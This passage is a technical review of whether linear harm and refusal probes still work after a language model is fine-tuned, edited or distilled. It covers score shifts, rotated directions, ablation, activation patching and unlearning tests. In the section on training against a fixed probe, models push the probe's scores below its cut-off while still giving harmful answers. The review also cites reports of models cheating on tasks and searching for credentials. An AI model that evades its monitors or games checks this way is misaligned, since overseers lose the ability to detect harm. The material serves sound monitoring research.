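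To find out whether a probe's score is related to the refusal rate, researchers would need an edit they can apply at several strengths, a probe whose score starts well below its maximum, and the same harmful and harmless prompts for both measurements. Reblitz-Richardson's edit of Llama is a starting point because it was applied at both half and full strength. The refusal rate was 90% before the edit, 90% at half strength and 47.5% at full strength, while moral judgement declined at each step. Training a harm probe at zero, half and full strength, on prompts that the original model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, would give the first three points on a curve of probe score against refusal rate.

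## Probes carried over unchanged from the original model

A retrained probe can learn a new direction, but a carried-over probe succeeds only if harmful and harmless prompts still differ along the direction it learned on the original model. If the cut-off is also fixed, the prompts' scores must still fall on the correct sides of it. A carried-over probe therefore tests whether the original model's encoding of harm still distinguishes these prompts in the edited model.

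A carried-over probe's success is in one respect better evidence than a retrained probe's. A retrained probe fits thousands of weights to a few hundred prompts, so it can pick up any difference between the classes in the edited model's activations, including one the edit created. A carried-over probe's weights are fixed, so they can't adapt to such a difference. Failure is harder to interpret, because a low score may mean that the model no longer distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, or only that it now does so along another direction.

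### Shift, rotation and loss of separation

Suppose the original probe gives harmful prompts an average score of +2 and harmless ones an average of −2. Scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 0. The probe then classifies Φ(2) = 98% of prompts correctly. Its AUROC depends only on the distance d between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

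AUROC = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(4/√2) = 0.998.

Suppose an edit lowers every score by 4, so harmful prompts average −2 and harmless ones −6. The probe then flags only 2% of harmful prompts and almost no harmless ones, so its accuracy is 51%. AUROC stays at 0.998. Raising every score by 4 would also give 51% accuracy, but the probe would flag 98% of harmless prompts. A shift like this happens when an edit adds roughly the same vector to every activation and part of that vector lies along w.

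An edit can also rotate the direction that separates the classes. If each class's activations form a round cloud of the same size and the direction rotates by an angle θ, the distance between the clouds along the old probe's direction is only cos θ times the full distance. A 60° rotation halves it, from 4 standard deviations to 2. AUROC falls to 0.921, and accuracy falls to 84% if the cut-off is still midway between the classes.

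Those two numbers would be the same if the edit had left the direction unchanged and moved the classes closer together, from 4 standard deviations apart to 2. Distinguishing these cases requires a retrained probe.

| Effect of the edit | Carried-over probe, accuracy | Carried-over probe, AUROC | Retrained probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| All scores lowered by 4 | 51% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
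| Direction turned by 60° | 84% | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| Distance between classes halved | 84% | 0.921 | 0.921 |

Real edits can do all three at once. If a study reports only one number for a carried-over probe, readers can't tell which of the three happened.

### Six models that had almost stopped refusing

Lee and colleagues tested six chat models with harm probes carried over from the original models, after damaging fine-tuning had cut refusal of harmful prompts to 6% or less. They took 72 readings, covering four depths per model and three training runs, and report both AUROC and accuracy.

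AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, so most of the old probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Accuracy at the original cut-off ranged from 0.500 to 0.950 and was at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 readings, where guessing gives 0.50. This matches the pattern in the second row of the table. To check whether shifted scores were responsible, Lee and colleagues measured how far the average score had moved, in standard deviations of the original scores. Accuracy tended to be lower when the average had moved further (rank correlation −0.80).

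The shift mostly made the probes label harmful prompts as harmless. On a smaller test with 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, some probes had an accuracy of 0.33 or 0.34, about the one third that a probe would score by labeling every prompt harmless. If such a probe had been used to monitor for harmful prompts, it would have stopped flagging them at about the time the model stopped refusing, and someone watching it could easily have concluded that the model had lost its representation of harm.

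The AUROC figures are somewhat inflated because the probes were fitted and tested on the same prompts. The probes beat the text-only baseline of 0.834 to 0.846 in 67 of 72 readings, but the comparison slightly favored them because the baseline was cross-validated. When the test was repeated on Llama-3.1-8B with separate prompts for fitting and testing, the probes' AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, against 0.813 for a text-only classifier, so the weakest probe barely beat the classifier.

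If the scores have shifted, the obvious fix is to move the cut-off too. Lee and colleagues did this using only harmless prompts, scoring 100 of them on the fine-tuned model and setting the new cut-off at the 95th percentile of their scores, so that about 5% of harmless prompts would be falsely flagged. In the worked example, this would restore accuracy almost completely, to 97%.

Recalibration had mixed results on real models. On OLMo-2-7B, accuracy after recalibration was 0.96 to 0.97 at layer 9 but 0.63 to 0.70 at layer 24. On Llama, recalibration helped in eight of twelve cases and hurt in four. In the Llama test with separate prompts, it raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on harmful prompts and accuracy on harmless prompts) from 0.602 to 0.713.

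A gain of that size is about what one should expect. With normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.88, which is near the middle of the Llama range, a cut-off that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches only 51% of harmful ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 73%. Recalibration removes the effect of the shift, but it can't restore separation that the old probe has lost. On a Llama model fine-tuned on harmless data, recalibration even lowered balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points, probably because the original cut-off was already closer to the best one.

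### The same separation in models that were never aligned

Lee and colleagues' base models are the best argument against reading a high AUROC on a model that no longer refuses as a sign that its safety training partly survives. Probes detected harm almost as well in these models (0.907 to 0.944) as in the chat models made from them (0.946 to 0.976). At each layer, the chat model was ahead by only 0.026 to 0.043.

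Even if an edit completely undid safety training, a harm probe would still have an AUROC of about 0.93, so alignment could account for at most 0.03 or 0.04 of an edited model's score. Lee and colleagues attribute the separation that remains without safety training to pretraining.

The base-model probes were trained on the base models themselves, so their scores show that harm was readable before alignment, but not that it was readable along the direction the chat model uses. Testing that would require training a probe on either a base model or its chat version and applying it unchanged to the other.

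Maruyama and Pace tested how well harm directions transferred between 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. Each direction was the difference between the mean layer 15 activations on harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca. Directions from very early in pretraining (1,000 and 10,000 steps) worked throughout pretraining but did much worse on the chat-trained checkpoints. Directions from about 80,000 steps onwards worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and the chat models. The chat models' directions also worked on checkpoints from about that stage onwards. The final harm direction therefore seems to have been largely in place well before alignment began.

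In the same experiment, the direction from the randomly initialised model, which had learned nothing, also reached a high AUROC on later checkpoints. Maruyama and Pace think that it picked up differences in vocabulary, since rewording the test prompts lowered the AUROC of early checkpoints from above 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. A carried-over direction can therefore score well without capturing anything that the earlier model understood about harm. Their write-up is an exploratory post that LessWrong's automated screening rejected, so it deserves less weight than the other studies here, although its code and directions are public.

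### How far the direction turns

Tsatsos tested more carefully how probes transfer from a base model to its successors. He trained harm probes on four base models, using XSTest, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model. The reasoning model was made by distillation, in which the base model learns from reasoning text written by a stronger model. He also measured the angle between the difference-in-means vectors of each base model and its successors.

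| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Distilled model: angle, change in AUROC | Chat model: angle, change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, −0.003 | 33.6°, −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, −0.011 | 24.2°, +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, +0.003 | 17.4°, +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, +0.010 | 17.1°, +0.006 |

The directions turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC barely changed. On prompts from OR-Bench, which the probes were not trained on, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. These are averages with wide error bars, and the XSTest data are compatible with a loss of 0.045 for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the results are consistent across the four families, and AUROC losses do not grow with the angle.

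Part of the explanation is that cos 35° is 0.82, so at an angle of 35° the old probe should keep about 82% of a new probe's separation. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930. With 82% of that separation, the old probe would have an AUROC of about 0.886, and Tsatsos measured 0.897. On all four distilled models, the old probe kept more of the separation than the angle predicts, between 88% and 98%. Some of the turning may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

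The rotation also has little to do with harm. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. A 30° rotation of the harm direction after an edit is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the edit affected the model's representation of harm in particular.

His results also suggest that much of what transfers so well may be a sensitivity to alarming requests, whether or not they are harmful. The probes' lead over text-only classifiers was 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest but ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. At their default cut-off, the base-model probes flagged 59 to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of everyday instructions, but they also flagged 29 to 42% of prompts that sounded alarming but were harmless.

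On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of those harmless prompts. AUROC on OR-Bench hardly changed, so the extra false alarms probably come from a shift in the scores. That shift is in the opposite direction from the one Lee and colleagues found, so no standard correction to the cut-off would work for both.

### After other edits

Tsatsos didn't measure behaviour, and none of his successor models came from an edit meant to remove refusal. Llorente-Saguer (2026) included such edits in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, which compared base models, chat models and chat models with their refusal direction removed, in four families of small models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Applying a chat model's harm direction to the edited version lowered AUROC by at most 0.003, though the direction turned by 11° to 42° between the two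 models.

Removing refusal left Llorente-Saguer's measurement unchanged, which is a very clean result for a carried-over probe but an unsurprising one given his method. He fitted the directions on AdvBench and Alpaca, two datasets that can be nearly separated by their words alone. He also took the largest value of each coordinate over all the tokens of the prompt, without a chat template. The measurement therefore probably detects alarming content anywhere in the prompt and has little to do with the decision to refuse, which seems to form at the end of the template.

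Safety training itself did more damage to one probe. In Gemma-3, the harm direction turned by 73° between the base model and the chat model. On the chat model, the base model's direction had an AUROC of 0.922, only 0.057 below that of the chat model's own direction. But with the cut-off set so that 1% of harmless prompts were flagged, the old direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, while the chat model's own direction caught 75.1%. The cut-off was set using the chat model's own scores, so a uniform shift can't explain this loss. AUROC averages over all cut-offs, so it can stay high even when detection falls sharply at the strict cut-offs a monitor needs.

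(The angle was again a poor guide. Under the assumption of round clouds, a turn of 73° should have reduced AUROC to about 0.72. Llorente-Saguer calculates angles from unscaled activations, and Tsatsos found that a few coordinates with huge values make such angles unstable.)

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning of models that write code turned their harmfulness directions by 54.4° on average. The probability that a reply would open with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With the paper's proposed defence, the directions turned by 20.4° and the probability was 0.34–0.77. Refusal was more likely when the directions turned less, but a defence that restrains fine-tuning would presumably reduce the turning of any direction, not just harmfulness directions. A probe can also remain useful after a 54.4° turn, which would lower AUROC from 0.998 to 0.95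 in the worked example.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that probes carried over unchanged often got worse after fine-tuning. He tested four kinds of probe on two models, across 2,520 combinations of update, layer and training sample. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43 to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method, but in only 1.9% of cases when the weights were stored at lower numerical precision. For harm probes, it fell by that much in 36% of cases overall. Since a third of the updates only changed the precision, the figure for fine-tuning must have been about half.

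Duan's fine-tuning was probably much lighter than distillation, yet Duan's probes degraded more than Tsatsos's. Differences in measurement might explain this. Duan used six fixed layers, including poor ones, while Tsatsos picked the layer that worked best on the base model. Duan also read the last token of the chat template, where chat models mostly group prompts by whether they will refuse, while Tsatsos averaged over the end of the bare prompt. Fine-tuning may disturb the chat template position more. Nobody seems to have compared the two positions on the same edited models.

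The most stable probe in Duan's study is the one he calls "refusal-compliance", whose AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 7.9% of cases. This stability doesn't show that a representation of refusal survives fine-tuning, because the probe's labels are XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, which makes it a harm probe. Its median AUROC before the updates was also 0.993, so the two classes could become considerably less separated before AUROC changed much.

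Probes retrained on the updated models regained most of the lost performance. The old probes did too, after a correction that realigned the new activations with the old ones without using labels. In a smaller test, this correction repaired all 111 damaged cases. In terms of the worked example, fine-tuning had mainly rotated or shifted the representation of harm rather than destroyed it. Similarly, in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), probes for harmful behaviour fitted on one fine-tuned model scored above chance on another in all 30 ordered pairs, although that is a low bar.

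### Training against a fixed probe

In the cases so far, any damage to the probe was a side effect. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the training objective was the probe's score. The successful runs described earlier updated the probe as the model changed. Other runs kept the probe fixed, and they show how a model can get a good probe score without becoming safer.

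The loss given earlier is zero once a token scores −1 or less. The quickest way to reduce it is to move the token's activation along −w, which is the same direction for every token in harmful and harmless text. The loss does not reward keeping the two kinds of text apart or writing a different answer, so training can reduce it by moving all activations the same way. In the worked example, lowering every score by 4 would bring the loss to zero for 84% of harmful prompts without changing the AUROC.

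The trained models did much the same. The probe loss went to zero, while the harm score of the answers stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The average probe scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful ones were on the harmless side of the boundary. A plot of the Llama model's activations over the first five training steps shows them shifting together across the boundary, with the two classes still separate. New probes trained on the resulting models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 of the starting models. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an abstract that appears to come from the same project, describes the same movement across a fixed boundary.

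The model still gave harmful answers after this training, but anyone who judged it by the fixed probe alone would have concluded that the training had worked. Reading the answers would have revealed the mistake. So would checking the probe's scores on harmless text, which had also fallen. If the model had become less harmful, there would be no obvious reason for its harmless text to score lower.

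Lee and colleagues' models had a similar shift, although their fine-tuning did not involve a probe. An auditor who finds that scores have moved past the old cut-off can't infer that a developer trained against the probe, because ordinary fine-tuning alone may have moved them.

### Reusing a probe in an audit

A carried-over probe appeals to auditors mainly because it needs no new labels or training, so they can run it on each new release of a model immediately. Under some conditions, the evidence supports reusing a probe to detect harmful requests. The old probe will probably still work after a change in numerical precision. After fine-tuning, its ranking often still holds but its cut-off may not, so the auditor should at least score a few hundred known harmless prompts on both versions of the model. If the average score has moved by a large part of a standard deviation, the old cut-off is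 unsafe.

But harmless prompts can't show whether the probe still detects harm. That takes a labelled test set, and an auditor who has one may as well retrain the probe too. The old probe is then useful as a comparison. If it does much worse than the new one, the edit has moved the representation of harm. If both do worse than before, the edit has probably damaged the representation, at least at that layer. The auditor should also keep the probe and its prompts away from the developer, since a fixed probe stops being useful once somebody trains the model against it.

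A harm probe carried over from the original model is a poor tool for deciding whether refusal persists. Such probes kept a high AUROC both when Lee and colleagues' models stopped refusing and when Tsatsos moved probes from base models to chat models that had since been trained to refuse.

An edited model that answers every request leaves no refusals on which to retrain a probe, so carrying over a *refusal* probe from the original model may be the only way to look for the old decision. None of the studies in this section carried over a probe trained on the model's own refusals. If such a probe still gave high scores to requests that the edited model now answers, the model might still be forming a decision to refuse that no longer reaches the output, or the probe might have been detecting harm from the start. Testing the probe on the original model's off-diagonal prompts would help to rule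 out the second explanation, but it wouldn't show that the old state could make the edited model refuse. To show that, researchers have to change the activations and observe how the answers change, as Lee and colleagues did when they copied the original model's activations into the damaged one.

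## Intervention tests of whether the model uses what a probe reads

As the example with eleven coordinates showed, a harm probe can succeed on directions that play no part in the model's decision to refuse. An intervention can identify the directions that do play a part. The researcher keeps the prompt fixed, changes the activations along one direction, and checks whether the answer changes. Testing more prompts of the same kind won't identify these directions, because every direction that tracks harm will still predict refusal.

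### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a general test and used it to check whether BERT uses grammatical information when it predicts words. For each of six properties, they trained a linear probe and used INLP to remove the directions that encoded the property from the final layer. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with 94% of the time before the removal. Because any large change to the activations might lower accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

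| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
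| Start of phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a model contains but does not use. A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the model. They print a rank correlation of "8.5", which must be a percentage, since recalculating it from their table gives about 0.09 in magnitude. But six properties are too few to establish that there is no relation, because a correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure, since named entities have the highest probe accuracy mainly because 86% of words share one label. Ranking the properties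 by how far the probe beats guessing gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy. A good probe score can therefore be badly misleading about a particular property's importance, as it was for phrase boundaries, but these data don't show that probe scores are worthless in general.

The result for phrase boundaries also applies only to the final layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase-boundary information from middle layers, BERT's predictions got somewhat worse. A harm direction could likewise affect a chat model's output at layer 14 but no longer do so by layer 30.

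INLP removes many directions, which is a serious weakness in this test. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the test for three of the properties and found that, for two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. With fine parts of speech, word accuracy was 14.6% after INLP and 4.9% after the random removal, so the result doesn't show whether BERT uses parts of speech. Mean Projection and LEACE, which remove far fewer directions, gave usable results. Accuracy fell to 65.4% and 71.0% respectively, while the matching random removals left it at about 94%. Most of INLP's 80-point drop therefore came from removing information other than parts of speech.

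Both studies also gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output step, which should restore its accuracy if the property was all it had lost. Accuracy recovered to about 97% on all three properties after Mean Projection or LEACE, but to only 87% for grammatical relations after INLP.

Removing random directions is still a fairly weak control. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, so 41 random directions typically contain about 5% of the variance, while directions that separate classes may contain much more. A stricter control would remove directions that contain as much variance but are unrelated to the property. Similarly, if removing a harm direction lowers the refusal rate and removing a random direction doesn't, the effect may come from information about harm, or from information about topic or tone that the direction also carries.

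### Detecting, steering and silencing

An independent study posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026 applied a similar test to refusal and to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It distinguishes three uses of a direction: detecting a behaviour by scoring activations along the direction, steering the behaviour by adding or subtracting the direction, and silencing it by removing the activations' component along the direction. Steering tests whether a push along the direction is enough to change the behaviour, while silencing tests whether the model needs that component to produce the behaviour.

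The study reports that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out data. It also reports that steering worked in every case and that stronger pushes had larger effects. Silencing a direction often failed, depending on how the researcher had computed it.

| Model and behaviour | Silencing the difference in means | Silencing the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
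| Llama-3, refusal | Works | Works |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Fails, behaviour rises 3 points | Works |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Works | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Fails, AUROC listed as 0.49 | Fails at three of four checkpoints |

The Mistral entry contradicts the general claim about detection. Its direction has an AUROC of 0.49, which is no better than chance, so there is no reason to expect that removing it would affect refusal. Unless that figure is a mistake or comes from a different setting, the entry isn't an example of a direction that detects a behavior but that the model doesn't use. The Gemma result and the Llama sycophancy result are better examples.

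According to the study, a difference in means can mix the signal that the model uses with another feature that varies within each class and happens to correlate with the label, such as formality or prompt length. Suppose the model refuses based on one coordinate, and a second coordinate only records how informal the prompt is. In the training set, harmful prompts average (1, 3) and harmless ones average (0, 0). The difference in means is then (1, 3), which points mostly towards informality. If a new harmful prompt in a neutral style is at (1, 0), removing its component along (1, 3) moves it to (0.9, −0.3), so nine tenths of the refusal signal remains.

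The example depends on the new prompt being unlike the training prompts. A harmful prompt at the training average would move from (1, 3) to (0, 0) and lose its signal, because removing a difference-in-means direction always makes the two training averages equal. So this explanation works best when the prompts used to test behaviour differ in style from those used to fit the direction, or when style varies a lot within a class. The failure on sycophancy doesn't need this explanation, since removing a logistic-regression direction usually leaves some difference between the classes.

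To test whether a direction has this problem, the study removes the direction along which prompts of the *same* class vary most, recomputes the difference in means, and takes the cosine between the old and new directions. In the example above, if informality is the main source of variation, the new direction is (1, 0) and the cosine is 0.32. The measured cosines were 0.12 for Mistral, 0.54 for Gemma, and at least 0.92 for both behaviours on Llama. On Gemma, silencing the recomputed direction lowered refusal by 17 points.

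The proposed check keeps the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and otherwise uses the recomputed one. It then silences the chosen direction and accepts it only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour lies entirely on the expected side of zero. Across 22 combinations, the check accepted 17 directions and raised a warning on five. The study counts all 22 results as correct, but the check was largely bound to agree with the silencing results, because the study chose the 0.80 threshold on the same 22 combinations and the final step is itself a silencing test.

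Repeating the silencing test on every new version of a model still seems like good advice, even if the threshold changes. But the study is one person's unreviewed work on two behaviours. It describes its sample as four model families, though its main results name only three, with Llama appearing twice.

Silencing a direction can't lower the refusal rate of an edited model that already answers every harmful request. The researcher has to ask instead what would bring refusal back.

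### Copying the original model's state into the damaged one

Lee and colleagues did this by activation patching. They ran an original chat model and its damaged, fine-tuned version on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's entire state with the original model's, for every token of the prompt and at each step of the reply. The damaged model's later layers then completed the computation.

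Refusal returned abruptly as the replacement moved to deeper layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the state at layer 12 produced refusals on 0 to 5% of harmful prompts, compared with 77 to 91% at layer 15 and 90 to 93% at layer 18, which is about as high as in the original model. The other five models had a similar jump. Across all six, after the heaviest fine-tuning, the jump came on average between 47 and 81% of the way through the layers.

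Lee and colleagues tested whether copying in any state at that depth would turn a harmful answer into a stock refusal, by using the original model's state for a different prompt. At layer 18 of Llama, the state for the same prompt restored refusal in 90 to 95% of cases, the state for another harmful prompt in 47 to 55%, and the state for a harmless prompt in at most 7%. The effect therefore depends on what the copied state contains, including, at layer 18, whether it comes from the request the model is answering. By layer 27, another harmful prompt's state worked as well as the same prompt's, which suggests that the state there carries little information beyond "refuse".

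Fine-tuning also changed the later layers, but they could still produce a refusal from an intact state. The changes to those layers are therefore not enough to remove refusal by themselves. They might still contribute by making the layers worse at producing a refusal from a damaged state, which this experiment can't test.

The jump at around layer 15 in Llama shows only how much of the computation the original model has to do before the damaged model can finish it. It doesn't show that refusal is located there, because the state copied at layer 15 reflects the work of every layer up to that point. The essential step could happen at layer 5, and the damaged layers between 5 and 15 could corrupt its result.

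Two further experiments by Lee and colleagues confirm that the restoring depth isn't a fixed location for refusal. When they repeated the fine-tuning on Llama with layers 0 to 17 held fixed, refusal still fell to 1% or less, and the depth at which copying restored it moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. They also found that the last layer at which the original model writes to its refusal direction was above the restoring depth in two models and below it in two others. Removing the direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal, so the direction still matters up to the output.

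The copying experiment also replaces thousands of numbers, whereas a probe reads a single weighted sum of them. Lee and colleagues tried copying only the one direction that captured most of the difference between the two models' states. On Llama and Yi, this restored at most 39% as much refusal as the full copy did. On OLMo-2-13B, it restored 89 to 100% as much. So on some models, refusal depends on more of the missing state than a single direction captures. A successful full copy is also no evidence that the harm probe's direction restored refusal. Testing that would require copying only the component along the probe's weights.

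### When a direction's effect changes between versions

An intervention result applies to the version of the model that researchers tested. Anthropic encountered this limit while preparing the 2026 system card, or safety testing report, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company took transcripts in which the finished model misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained and finished models continue them. Cheating on tasks and excessive initiative had increased most during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly.

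Anthropic then tried to trace these changes to individual features, which are directions in the activations that a sparse autoencoder finds automatically. It couldn't do so reliably, partly because the features' causal effects "often changed over the course of post-training". It also found no clear correlation between a feature's effect when steered and how much its activity had shifted.

For probes, this means that a score can stay the same across versions while the direction's effect on the model's behaviour changes. Suppose an auditor finds that removing a direction from version 1 cuts refusal by half. In version 2, the same direction might separate harmful prompts just as well but have a different effect on refusal, or none, so the auditor would have to repeat the intervention. The remark is only a qualitative observation about one model, and it concerns misbehaviour rather than refusal.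 It also covers a whole course of post-training, which presumably changes a model far more than a narrow edit does.

The system card also reports that steering against a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to search for credentials, because it continued its task by ordinary means. Moderate steering *towards* the same feature also reduced the searches, but because the model refused. Counting only credential searches would show the same effect from opposite interventions and hide the different reasons for it.

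### Compensation by later layers

Removing a direction may have little effect even if the model normally uses it, because the rest of the network compensates. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads across several models, and described the compensation as imperfect and noisy.

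Later layers can also restore erased information. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on the later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. A researcher who removes a harm direction at one layer should therefore check whether new probes on later layers can read harm again.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain compensation differently. In their account, some components always oppose the main signal, and removing the signal also removes their opposition. This looks like a repair, although nothing new has switched on. Suppose a refusal signal adds 4 to the model's preference for refusing and an opposing component responds by subtracting 2, leaving a net preference of 2. Removing the signal removes both effects, so the preference falls by only 2 and the signal looks half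 as strong as it was.

They tested this on true-or-false questions in four chat models, by varying the main signal in steps instead of simply deleting it. A step of +1 leaves the signal as it is, 0 puts it midway between its values for a true and a matching false statement, and −1 swaps it for the opposite value. Between −1 and +1, a component that always opposes the signal should respond in a straight line,

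contribution = a + γ × step,

with a negative γ. A component that switches on only after damage should stay flat and then bend. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the responses at steps in between. The experiments did not involve refusal, and Ahmad and colleagues had selected components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere.

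Both accounts of compensation make a failed silencing test hard to interpret, because the model may normally use the direction and still behave the same without it. But if refusal drops sharply despite any compensation, the direction probably mattered, unless the intervention broke something else in the model.

### Activations the model would never produce

An intervention may break something because it creates activations that never occur in normal use. Deleting a direction sets the activation along it to zero, which is not necessarily a neutral value. Suppose activations along a refusal direction average 6 for harmful prompts and 2 for harmless ones. The midpoint is 4, and setting the value to zero moves it well past the harmless average, to −2 on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use. Setting it to 2 would better imitate a harmless prompt.

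Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that even copying ordinary values can produce an abnormal combination. If a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. In their experiments, three common kinds of intervention, including patching along a difference in means, moved activations away from their normal distribution.

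Such a departure is often harmless, since later layers may ignore the directions in which it occurs. But it matters if it activates a pathway that the model never normally uses. The model could then refuse after steering, as the researcher predicted, through a mechanism unrelated to its ordinary refusals.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily one can detect such misleading successes. They gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt and could become active only under an intervention. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. Distance from normal activations was not a reliable warning sign. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures identified the misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, because those interventions tended to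 lie closer to normal activations than the genuine ones.

Their own test confines neurons further downstream to the range they show in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00). When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

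In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task relied on such neurons under one method. For that method, Liu and Chen ruled out the directions most likely to carry the real signal, then searched for any direction that would change the answer. Searches of this kind also readily found the planted pathways.

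None of these experiments tested refusal, but they affect which refusal results to trust. A direction fixed in advance from labelled prompts has less opportunity to exploit an unused pathway than one optimised to make the model refuse. Moderate changes are safer than large ones, though Liu and Chen's results show that staying close to normal activations does not guarantee a reliable result. The states that Lee and colleagues copied occur naturally in the original model but may not in the damaged one. Their harmless-prompt control makes a generic breakdown unlikely, but it can't exclude a pathway that only an intact harmful state would activate.

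## Tests on models whose true state is known

A harm probe that scores 0.93 on a model that no longer refuses is hard to interpret, partly because nobody knows independently what remains inside the model. Medical researchers first try a new diagnostic test on people who certainly have the disease and people who certainly don't. Researchers can check a probe the same way, by building models that certainly have a property and models that certainly lack it, then seeing whether the probe distinguishes them.

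Unlearning research has tested metrics on models known to have or lack particular knowledge. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on facts about invented authors and 30 on similar text without those facts. They rated each metric of forgetting by its AUROC for separating the two groups. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) rated 20 metrics this way, none of which was a linear probe. The worst, at 0.65, compares the geometry of two models' activations. One of the best, at 0.95, uses only the probabilities that the model gives to right and wrong answers, so metrics based on a model's internals are not automatically more reliable than those based on its output.

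Their own metric scored highest, at 0.97. It copies the tested model's activations at one layer into a model that knows the facts, and records how far the log-probability of the correct answer drops. It then divides this by the drop that the activations of a never-trained model cause:

erasure at a layer = (drop with the tested model) / (drop with the never-trained model),

limited to between 0 and 1. If the never-trained model's activations cost 4 units and the tested model's cost 1, erasure at that layer is 0.25. Models that had missed 10% and 50% of the target facts scored 0.15 and 0.50, so the metric also reflects how much a model lacks.

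These groups of models leave out the hardest case, a model that has the knowledge and doesn't show it.

### Present, absent and suppressed models

Kaleem (2026) added that case in *Compared to What?*. Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12. Two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, were trained on 48 people to be forgotten and 60 to be kept. The other 48 never appeared in training.

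| Reference model | How Kaleem made it | Why its state is known |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Trained a base model on the facts | It answers correctly about all 48 people |
| Absent | Retrained the same base model without those 48 people, three times | It never saw the facts |
| Suppressed | Unlearned the facts from the present model while holding its lower layers fixed | Activations in the fixed layers are identical to the present model's |

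In the suppressed models, only the last layer or roughly the last quarter of the layers could change. Kaleem compared all unlearned models at the earliest point where each answered at most 15% of the questions about the forgotten people, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the other questions, and had not become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

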